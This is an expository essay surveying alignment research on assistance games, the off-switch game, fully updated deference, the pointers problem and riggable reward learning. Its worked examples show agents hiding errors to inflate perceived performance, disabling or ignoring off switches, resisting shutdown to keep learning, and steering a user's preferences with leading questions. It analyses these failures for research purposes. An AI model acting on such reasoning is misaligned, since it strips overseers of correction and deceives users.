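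Lang and colleagues' main example is an agent that installs software on someone's computer and can add a command that hides error messages. When the log doesn't mention one of the programs, the user wonders whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. If she isn't suspicious enough, the agent gets the most reward by hiding errors. They call this deceptive inflation: the user overestimates the agent's work more than she would under the truly best policy, and the work looks better to her as a result. Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. The agent prints a long log that she would rather not read, because otherwise she might think it had skipped a step.

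They prove that a policy that is best by G_obs but not by G must show at least one of these faults compared with any policy that is best by G but not by G_obs. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what she sees.

Even knowing exactly what the user believes is sometimes not enough to infer what she wants. Suppose Dana sees only a note saying "inbox cleared". The assistant may have done careful work, worth 1 to her, or deleted client mail, worth −10. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that it deleted mail, the note is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 to her on average. She will prefer it to an honest request for help worth 0.3, and training will reward the note whether or not the assistant deleted client mail. Telling the training algorithm about her 5% doesn't solve this, because her comparisons depend only on the average, which would also be 0.45 if careful work were worth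 0 and deleting mail were worth 9.

Lang and colleagues describe exactly when this kind of ambiguity remains, and it disappears in their second example, about long logs. They also tested a version of RLHF that takes the person's beliefs into account on four small simulated cases. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them. The new version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

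If no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward. This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's, but narrower, because it assumes that the person chooses by the exponential rule. The error can still grow large if her beliefs barely distinguish between outcomes that differ in value.

### Learning the human model as well

If a fixed human model causes these mistakes, the assistant could try to learn both Dana's preferences and the model from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour cannot determine both, even if the learner favours simple explanations.

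"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits a person into a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Together, p and R explain her policy π, everything she would do in every situation, if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the AI already knows π perfectly, so more observation cannot help. Any reward function can still explain her behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce π.

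Preferring simple explanations might seem to rule out such tricks. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. A program that describes any correct pair can also produce π with a few more lines, so no correct pair can be much simpler than π itself. But three absurd explanations need only a few lines beyond π:

- Dana wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
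- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, each for its own sake.
- She wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the worst thing by her own lights.

The right explanation has a similar problem. If we reverse all of Dana's wants and replace her planner with one that reverses its input before using it, the two reversals cancel. The new pair therefore predicts the same behaviour, and it is about as simple as the original, so a preference for simplicity cannot be relied on to distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

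These proofs assume a programming language that can express the reversals and other steps briefly, as ordinary ones can. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable account of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it must describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to specify by how much. People also disagree about what counts as irrational and change their minds about it, so some intentions may have no definite content to find.

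People work out each other's intentions all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the theorem, because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and could not have derived these from behaviour alone. This seems right, and it makes the theorem less discouraging than it first appears. Designers have to build in some assumptions of this kind, but the theorem does not show that good ones are hard to find.

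One approach is to study people whose goals are already known. Trainers could watch Dana sort practice inboxes according to written instructions and learn how haste affects her choices. Laidlaw and colleagues built their human model this way, from people whose blueprints were known. The approach has to assume that Dana makes the same mistakes with her own mail as in an exercise. Another approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts from the exponential rule and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational person. It assumes that people are not too far from the rule.

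A broad prior, which gives some probability to many human models, would let the assistant consider that Dana may be hurried, careless or distracted. This helps only if those models predict different behaviour in some situation. "Hurried, and wants her mail answered" and "unhurried, and slightly prefers deleting" both predict that she deletes 70% of her messages before catching a train, so observing thousands more of those decisions would not distinguish them. Observing her on a quiet Sunday might, provided she wants the same things on Sundays.

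The assistant could also combine several kinds of evidence. Freedman and colleagues list demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, spoken instructions and how people leave their surroundings. Dana's haste affects her deletions but probably not what she says over coffee the next day. But the framework they use treats each kind of evidence as a choice from a set of options, so the assistant needs to know what else Dana could have said or done. Even "I was in a hurry" counts as evidence only if the assistant assumes that she is honest and understands her own behaviour.

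### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Dana could also simply write down what she wants, but people leave things out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat a written reward function as evidence of the real goal, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward function if following it in those situations would give good results by her true goal:

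$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^\top \phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

The vector w̃ contains the weights she wrote down, such as a bonus for reaching a target and a penalty for crossing grass, and w is a candidate for the true weights. M̃ is the environment she had in mind, ξ is a route the robot might take there if it followed w̃, and φ(ξ) gives the features of that route. The exponential choice rule applies again, this time to her choice among the reward functions she could have written.

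*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of Alice, who designs a robot for a landscape of dirt and grass and forgets that there might be lava. Her landscape had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the robot can't infer from her reward function how she values lava. A robot that took the function literally would drive straight through it. The paper's robot instead samples many reward functions that fit the evidence and chooses a route that does well even under the worst of them.

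*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method on maps that were 5% lava. In the simple versions, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot had 50 raw measurements of each square and nothing that identified lava directly. It still avoided lava when the written reward used those measurements, but it did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

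By the same reasoning, a cautious assistant would leave the landlord's letter alone. If Dana wrote "one point for every deleted message" while looking at a page of newsletters, her rule is weak evidence of what she wants done with letters from landlords. But caution can also make an assistant miss benefits, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

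The method also needs a lot of information about the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the assistant knows which reward functions she could have written and how the agent would behave under the one she chose. The assistant must also know which situations she had in mind. If it wrongly thinks that Dana was looking at the landlord's letter when she wrote her rule, it will conclude that she wanted the letter deleted. Its list of possible goals must include one close to her true goal. Its model of her errors allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If Dana forgets her tax records every time she writes a rule, even with the records in front of her, the assistant will become more and more certain that she doesn't need them.

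## When uncertainty about the goal leads to deference, and when it stops

An assistant has no reason to check with Dana before deleting her tax records if it is certain she doesn't need them. If it is unsure, it may have a good reason to check, and even to let her switch it off. If so, the pointer goal itself would lead to deference, which means letting a person's decision override the agent's own estimate of what is best.

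A fixed goal usually discourages deference. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if it places no value on its own survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason.

### The off-switch game

Suppose the assistant is considering deleting 200 old messages. Let U be the deletion's value to Dana. She knows U, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant can delete the messages immediately, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the deletion and wait for Dana to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

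If Dana always decides correctly, she allows the deletion when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so on average waiting is at least as good as either alternative:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Waiting is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative. For example, suppose the deletion is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. Deleting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because Dana stops the assistant in the one case in ten where the deletion would hurt her.

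The argument depends on the link between her decision and U. If lightning controlled the switch instead of her, and was equally likely to strike whatever the deletion was worth, waiting would be worth only a fraction of the average value of deleting. The assistant would do at least as well by deleting at once if that average was positive, or by switching itself off if it was not.

### When the person makes mistakes

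Now suppose that Dana decides wrongly with probability ε, whether the deletion is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)\times 10 \;-\; 0.1\,\varepsilon\times 20 \;=\; 9 - 11\varepsilon$$

This is more than 7 only if ε is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the assistant is 99% sure that the deletion is good, deleting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so ε must be below about 0.02 for waiting to be better.

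| Probability that deleting is good | Best option without asking | Asking, if Dana never errs | Asking is best if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (switch off) | 5 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.002 |

The assistant tolerates the most mistakes from Dana when deleting and doing nothing look about equally good. As it becomes more confident that deleting is right, it expects her to catch fewer bad deletions, while her mistakes would still block good ones. When she hurried to catch her train, the assistant came to favour "delete everything" by 2,981 to 1. At those odds, and with these payoffs, it would wait for her decision only if it expected her to be wrong less than about once in 1,500 times.

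An AI is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler doesn't know when it should be stopped, so the car should not offer the child an off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, following the exponential choice rule. They assume that the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then

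$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

π(U) is the probability that the person lets the agent go ahead, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrides the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because her interventions depend on U, and it shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of U. The second term is the loss her interventions would cause if they were unrelated to U.

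Later work extended the result beyond these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone is not sufficient, as the table shows.

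If designers make an agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies, it may defer when acting would be better. Suppose that deleting is good with probability 0.9 and that Dana is wrong a quarter of the time. An assistant built to believe that the probability is 0.5 will ask her, which has an expected value of 6.25. A well-calibrated assistant would delete at once, which has an expected value of 7. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from.

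### When the person and the agent know different things

In the original game, Dana knows everything the assistant knows, but a capable assistant may have read thousands of messages that she has forgotten. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that when each side has private information, an agent may do best to act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational.

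In their example, a person wants to delete some files with code that the agent has obtained. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

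If the agent always asks, she learns nothing about the code from the question. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Part of the gain comes from the fact that she can now infer from being asked that the code is new.

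Giving the person more information can make the agent ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks when she sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best policy is for the agent to run one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct cases where allowing the agent one more possible message changes it from always asking to almost never asking. But if the agent can tell her everything it knows, always asking is again one of the best policies.

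These agents act alone because doing so earns more of the payoff they share with the human. Garber and colleagues say this can be a problem because the payoff function may leave out part of what the human cares about, and then higher payoffs can leave the human worse off. They don't know how often cases like theirs occur in practice.

Their model keeps the assumption that asking does no harm, which the original result needs. If Dana never made a mistake and the assistant was 99% sure, asking her would add only 0.2 to the expected value. If interrupting her did more harm than that, asking would not be worth it.

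### Learning makes the agent less obedient

The off-switch game lasts one round, but Dana gives her assistant instructions every day. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows the order, and its autonomy advantage is how much more reward it earns on average than a robot that always obeys.

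The best robot infers the human's preferences from all her orders so far and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. On average it never does worse than a robot that always obeys, and the two behave identically only if the human never makes mistakes. If she makes mistakes, the best robot follows fewer orders as it learns, until it follows only the ones that are best for her. Its advantage over the obedient robot is eventually larger with a less reliable person, although it learns more slowly from her.

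This assumes that the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues simulated robots choosing among ten actions, with rewards that depended on ten features of each action. They gave some robots too few features and others too many. The robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could earn less than a robot that always obeyed. The robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, and still earned more than a robot that always obeyed.

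If Dana's assistant ignores who sent a message, for example, there may be no goal on its list that makes leaving the landlord's letter the best action. In that case it will never follow her order to leave the letter, because it always chooses what is best under some estimate of her preferences.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to test whether its model is adequate. If it is, a robot that adopts whichever goal makes the orders most probable should nearly always obey the first order it receives. The robot can therefore obey for a trial period and work out how often it would have followed each order if that order had been the first. A rate well below 100% suggests that its model is inadequate, so it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, a robot using this test did better than one without it when features were missing from their models, and just as well when none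 were missing. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

### A faulty robot that ignores the off switch

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case that this test would miss. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) A robot's world model treats two actions as one, and whenever the robot performs that action, it does the worse of the two. In Dana's inbox, the assistant might treat archiving and deleting as the same action, and always delete. It would record a correct prediction every time she archived a message during the trial, so it would pass the test perfectly and then start deleting her mail.

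Carey's main example concerns an error in the reward function. A robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path that is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot computes the value of the risky path as 2 or +54. Both are more than the safe path's 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky path whatever the human says. In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and the risky path is really worth −50, which lowers the human's average reward by 2.5. She gets at most 2 in the other cases, so her average is negative whatever orders she gives.

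An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing, while shutting down is worth 0. It is still uncertain about what the human wants, but ignoring her is better under both possibilities it considers. The off-switch game theorem doesn't apply because it requires the robot's beliefs about her reward to be correct.

Carey finds that the robot can be safe if designers hard-code the response to the switch. The human can then order the safe path and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average value of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the part of the environment where the switch works, the faulty version avoids it, and the average value is negative again. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, together with an agent that has no reason to remove or bypass it.

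The example shows that an agent can be uncertain and still ignore the switch exactly when people most need it. It does not show how likely this failure is, because the 10% error rate and the size of the loss are invented. An assistant that is falsely confident for any of the reasons in the previous section can fail in the same way. Suppose it is 99% sure that Dana wants the 200 messages gone, when the evidence, read correctly, supports only 50%. If it expects her to answer wrongly 5% of the time, it will delete them without asking, because it values deleting at 9.7 and asking at about 9.4. At the correct probability of 50%, deleting is worth −5 on average and asking is worth 4.25.

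### The problem of fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision about the switch is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. If the agent can also learn in other ways, it may have a reason to disable the switch, find out what the human wants, and then decide whether to act.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) object to the whole approach because of this possibility, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and rushes to the off switch.

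The AI should now conclude that blue paperclips are wrong. Suppose it thinks the two remaining theories are equally likely, and that the best it could achieve under the true one is worth 1. Suppose people would achieve 0.6 on their own after shutting it down, and that finding out which theory is true would reduce the value achieved by 0.05.

| Option | If people want red paperclips | If people want yellow staples | Average |
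|---|---|---|---|
| Make red paperclips | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Make half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accept shutdown | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refuse, find out, then act | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the last option were unavailable, the AI would accept shutdown, even though it thinks people would do a worse job than it could. With more theories to choose between, its guesses would be worth even less, and it would defer to people who achieved much less than 0.6. This is the original argument for deference. But the AI prefers the last option if it can carry it out. It doesn't have to know which theory is true, only that it will be able to find out. The prospect of learning later is therefore a reason to resist shutdown now.

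It might seem that a designer could prevent this by making some of the uncertainty permanent. Some of it may be permanent anyway, because different goals can lead to the same actions, as in Lazarski and Fisac's block example. But uncertainty that no evidence can reduce makes no difference to how the agent behaves. After it has learned all it can, the agent ranks each outcome x by an average:

$$\bar U(x) = \sum_i P(U_i \mid \text{all obtainable evidence})\; U_i(x)$$

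The probabilities no longer change, so Ū is a fixed function. If the AI stayed forever split between red paperclips and yellow staples, it would act exactly like an AI with the constant goal of making both, and would have the same reason to avoid shutdown.

Hiding the information from the agent doesn't solve the problem either. The agent defers because it expects people's actions to serve their true goal. If those actions depend on the goal, the agent can usually learn about the goal by watching them, and if they don't, people's decisions give it no reason to defer. People could also avoid revealing anything by taking actions that work well under every remaining theory of the goal, but a more capable agent could probably find actions that work even better under all of them.

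### What the replies establish

One reply accepts the arithmetic but denies that the agent's refusal would be bad. If people's real goal is among the candidates and the evidence leads the agent to it, they get 0.95 if it refuses and 0.6 if they shut it down. Like the toddler in the car, they would be stopping something that was going well. On this view, the argument shows a danger only if the agent learns the wrong goal. The fault would then lie in the prior or the human model, and giving the agent a fixed goal instead would not help.

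This reply requires designers to get the learning procedure right, which is the step people hoped to avoid. If designers had a prior and a human model sure to lead to the right goal, they would have little need for an off switch. They want one because they expect to make mistakes. An agent that has learned everything it can from people will act on whatever goal its learning procedure has reached, even if that goal is wrong, so uncertainty about the goal offers less protection against these mistakes than it seemed to.

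Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, debated this with Yudkowsky in a 2022 exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. Russell argues that the agent would start with a weak prior and gradually narrow it, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. He thinks an AI could become certain that people want nothing but office supplies, as the paperclip AI is, only if someone had given every other goal a probability of zero. He also asks what would be wrong with an agent that kept observing, if this were guaranteed to be harmless. Without that guarantee, the agent would have a reason to ask first.

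Yudkowsky replies that the agent will stop learning and act once it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. It can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would, on average, end at a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about.

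Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a rule for learning human preferences is much easier to write than the preferences themselves. Russell compares this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing a correct algorithm is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky accepts this as progress towards an AI that nobody would need to correct. But he says it does not help with shutdown, because if the rule contains an error, the resulting AI will not let anyone fix the error.

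They also disagree about how much a small error matters. Russell says that if the learned goal differs from the true one by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve without the AI. This is true by definition if the 0.1% measures lost value, but it doesn't show that a small mistake in the human model leads to only a small loss. Skalse and Abate found that even very mild mistakes can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. But the evidence that people don't want to be killed is overwhelming and comes from both what they say and what they do, so a model would have to be badly wrong to miss it.

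The critics have shown that uncertainty gives an agent no lasting reason to accept correction. This follows from how such an agent makes decisions, and doesn't assume that the agent wants to make paperclips or is extremely intelligent. But they haven't shown that every usable prior leads to disaster. Russell's side has shown that a well-specified agent defers when deference is useful and that its later refusals would be good for people, but not how to specify such an agent or how to tell from the outside whether someone has succeeded.

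In practice, how long an agent keeps deferring depends a lot on how soon it runs out of things to learn. Dana's wishes are complicated and she is easy to ask, so her assistant might have good reason to consult her for years. Designers could use that time to improve their models of people. An agent that expects to have great influence for a long time should be willing to wait a long time for even a little more information about its goal. But waiting helps only if the agent interprets the new evidence correctly. If the assistant misreads Dana's haste, more observations make the error worse.

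A designer might try to make the agent treat a shutdown attempt as a sign that its way of learning from people is faulty. The designer would have to include that possibility in the agent's prior and specify what counts as evidence for it. The agent would then learn about it as it does any other possibility, and could again come to expect that it would do better by continuing. Some researchers therefore want accepting correction to be part of the goal itself, so that it doesn't depend on the agent being unsure.

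## What counts as the intention, and how an agent could change it

The off-switch game assumes that Dana has a definite goal before the assistant starts looking for it, and that this goal stays the same while the assistant looks. Either assumption can fail. What Dana wants may depend on things that exist only in her own picture of the world, and an assistant that can influence her may find it easier to change what she wants than to provide it.

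### Caring about things nobody observes

Dana wants her clients to be satisfied, but she cannot observe their satisfaction. She infers it from emails, late payments and occasional phone calls. Statisticians call an inferred quantity like this a latent variable. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that people's values depend mostly on latent variables, which makes it hard even to say what an AI should be learning when it learns someone's values.

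People care about how things really are, so Dana would not be content with clients who only seem satisfied. But they think about the world in their own terms, such as clients, friends and trees, and some of the things they care about may not exist. Someone who wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy wants more than to believe they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an assistant serving this wish should bring about.

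Wentworth makes the problem precise by treating the person as an ideal reasoner. She has a model M of the world, a network of causes and effects among variables X, most of which she never observes. Her utility function u scores each possible state of those variables, and she chooses the action with the highest expected score according to her own model:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_M\left[u(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(a)\right]$$

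Here do(a) means that she takes action a. She never has to calculate u in full. If u has one term for every person alive and her choice affects only one client, she compares that client's term under each action. So she can care about people she will never meet without this ever affecting what she does. An assistant that watches her cannot learn how much she cares about them, even if she makes no mistakes and the assistant has a perfect model of how she chooses.

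The assistant has its own model of the world, with different variables. Dana's u is defined only on her variables, so the assistant can't apply it until something settles which parts of its own model, if any, correspond to "client satisfaction". Finding that correspondence is the pointers problem. The assistant could use Dana's model instead, but then it would share her mistaken predictions.

Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a distant country, but few of the pictures show it. People rank these worlds low only when they notice mass graves in a news photograph, so the AI concludes that they want mass killings kept out of the news. They could rank the AI's actions instead, but only if they could predict the consequences and had the concepts to describe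 them. People in premodern times, for example, could not have judged a proposal for genetic engineering.

### When the assistant's picture is better

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski separates this mismatch from related problems, such as people's limited ability to evaluate their own values. His example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition, though many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people could not understand the psychologists' account, while an AI used it and had no variable for depression at all. The AI would know more about how to help, but its model would not include the thing people had asked it to remove.

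The AI should not try to convince people that their depression is gone. Making the AI use people's cruder model would also be a waste. Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that the AI should then fail gracefully instead of acting on a bad one.

Demski would rather judge the match from the person's side, so the AI should use models that people believe track the things they care about. A patient can believe that an eminent psychiatrist judges her depression better than she does without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. She has to believe that the psychiatrist's estimates correlate with the truth. If the AI aimed to agree with her own estimates instead, it would have a reason to fool her.

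This is an improvement because Dana would not have to understand the assistant's model of her clients. But it makes her opinion about who is reliable part of the pointer. That opinion can be wrong, and a persuasive assistant could influence it.

Demski's ghost example is harder to deal with. In it, a woman explains her honesty, her diligence and her not murdering her relatives by what her ancestors' ghosts would want. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she might keep all these values and drop the explanation. She might instead keep only pleasures that never depended on ghosts, such as dancing, or try to work out what she would have come to value without the belief in ghosts. Even an AI that could predict her reaction would not know what she wants, because she doesn't trust that reaction herself. A commenter on Demski's post replies that few of a person's values depend on ghosts, so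 she would still protect her family. Most changes of belief probably do leave most of a person's values intact. When one doesn't, a designer might point the AI at what the person would want after careful reflection, but that raises other problems.

### How a changeable intention rewards changing it

Demski's earlier work on what he calls stable pointers to value asks how an agent can keep aiming at a goal that it is still learning. An agent that wants a high score might take over whatever produces the score. The remedy is to make it judge plans by its present estimate of the goal, while it is still planning. If x is the outcome of plan a, the two kinds of agent choose differently:

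$$\text{seeking a high future score: } \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{later}}(x) \mid a]$$

$$\text{using the present estimate: } \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{now}}(x) \mid a]$$

The first agent gains by replacing its scoring rule with one that gives everything full marks. The second agent predicts that this plan would leave the inbox unchanged, which is bad according to its current estimate. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, a term for an agent interfering with its own reward.

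An agent that never touches its scoring rule can still gain by changing what a person intends. Suppose Dana has not decided whether her newsletters should go straight to the archive (answer A) or whether she wants a summary of each one (answer B). The assistant can score 10 if she chooses A and 3 if she chooses B, and it considers both equally likely. Its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. If asking her a leading question late at night would raise the probability of A to 0.9, the expected score would become 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3. The assistant would therefore give up any amount less than 2.8 points to ask it that way.

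The assistant has an incentive to influence Dana's answer because her answer determines its goal. If it were trying to discover a preference she already had, a leading question would only make her answer less informative. The proxy objection doesn't explain this failure either, because the assistant is pursuing exactly the goal its designers wrote, "whatever Dana ends up choosing".

### Learning that an agent can rig

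*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to produce. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its values change only when someone tells it. If it asks, it will care only about cake and will bake one, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking.

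One way to prevent this is to require that no action predictably changes how probable the agent thinks each set of values is. If C(u) means that utility function u is the correct one, then for every action a,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(C(u) \mid a)\right] = P(C(u))$$

Armstrong calls this conservation of expected ethics. It resembles the rule for ordinary evidence that your probability today should equal the average of what you expect it to be tomorrow. But this condition isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It expects that if it asks about values, the answer will be "the right one is whichever is harder". The probabilities of cake and death both stay at one half on average, which meets the condition, but the agent still avoids asking because asking lowers its expected score from 1.5 to 1. The condition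 must also hold given any fact about the world, and Armstrong says it isn't clear how to design an agent that meets it.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while they pursue it. A learning process gives each reward function R a probability after a complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment μ determine those probabilities and the history serves only as evidence about μ:

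$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

A process is unriggable if, from any point on, the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 if the parent says "banker", and being a doctor is worth 1 if the parent says "doctor".

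| What the child expects | Type of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable, but influenceable | It can change the answer, but not in a direction the child can predict |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks the answer |

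In the riggable case, the child would ask the mother even if asking lost it 1 point, because 9 is still more than 1. That point is wasted by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process guarantees waste of this kind under some relabelling of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process does.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns one point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to earn the point when the other side wins. The reward functions for a white win and a black win each keep a probability of one half, so the agent hasn't rigged the process, but it can now earn its reward by losing on purpose.

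Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world, where an agent could visit a parent and then collect money or a stethoscope. Each step cost 0.1. When both parents were sure to say "doctor", the standard agent went straight for the money without asking, because asking would have changed its goal. It valued the result at 4.9 because it still gave each career a probability of one half, but the result was worth −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. When the mother was sure to say "banker", the agent went to hear her say so before collecting the money, because predicting her answer did not count.

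### What the remedies cost

Armstrong and colleagues make learning uninfluenceable by defining the agent's goal in terms of a situation it cannot affect. An agent told to maximise whatever reward people write in an envelope during the next hour could write the reward itself. That would not help if it were told to maximise the reward people would have written had they never switched it on, because its own note is no evidence of what they would have written. In the grid world, an agent built on this principle went straight to the stethoscope when both parents would have said "doctor", and scored 0.9.

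The designers had to choose the hypothetical situation in advance. In the experiment, they chose one where the agent goes to the mother, so only her answer counted. They would also have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can use. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so ruling out manipulation this way makes later changes difficult.

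The remedy can also block legitimate learning. Suppose Dana wants a long thread deleted, but the assistant finds a signed contract in it and shows her. She changes her mind. If the goal depends on what she would have wanted without an assistant, her new wish doesn't count, because without the assistant she would never have seen the contract.

Armstrong proposes another remedy, which compensates the agent for changes in its goal. When a signal changes its utility function from u to v, its score becomes

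$$U = v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid u \to v) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid u \to u)$$

leaving out constants from earlier changes. The arrows show whether the change goes through or fails. Suppose the assistant expects 6 from its present goal. If Dana chooses A, its expected score is 10 − 10 + 6 = 6, and if she chooses B it is 3 − 3 + 6 = 6. It has no reason to push her either way, but it has no reason to find out what she wants either. It would also sacrifice anything it might value tomorrow for a tiny gain by today's goal. If clearing space mattered today, it might delete records that it expected to need as soon as Dana answered.

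The designers could instead have the assistant serve Dana's current wishes, so that it gains nothing by changing them later. Its goal would change whenever hers did, and its plans would be as inconsistent as her wishes. Serving her wishes as they were when she switched it on would be more stable, but as Demski points out, the assistant might then manipulate her later self or stop her from shutting it down.

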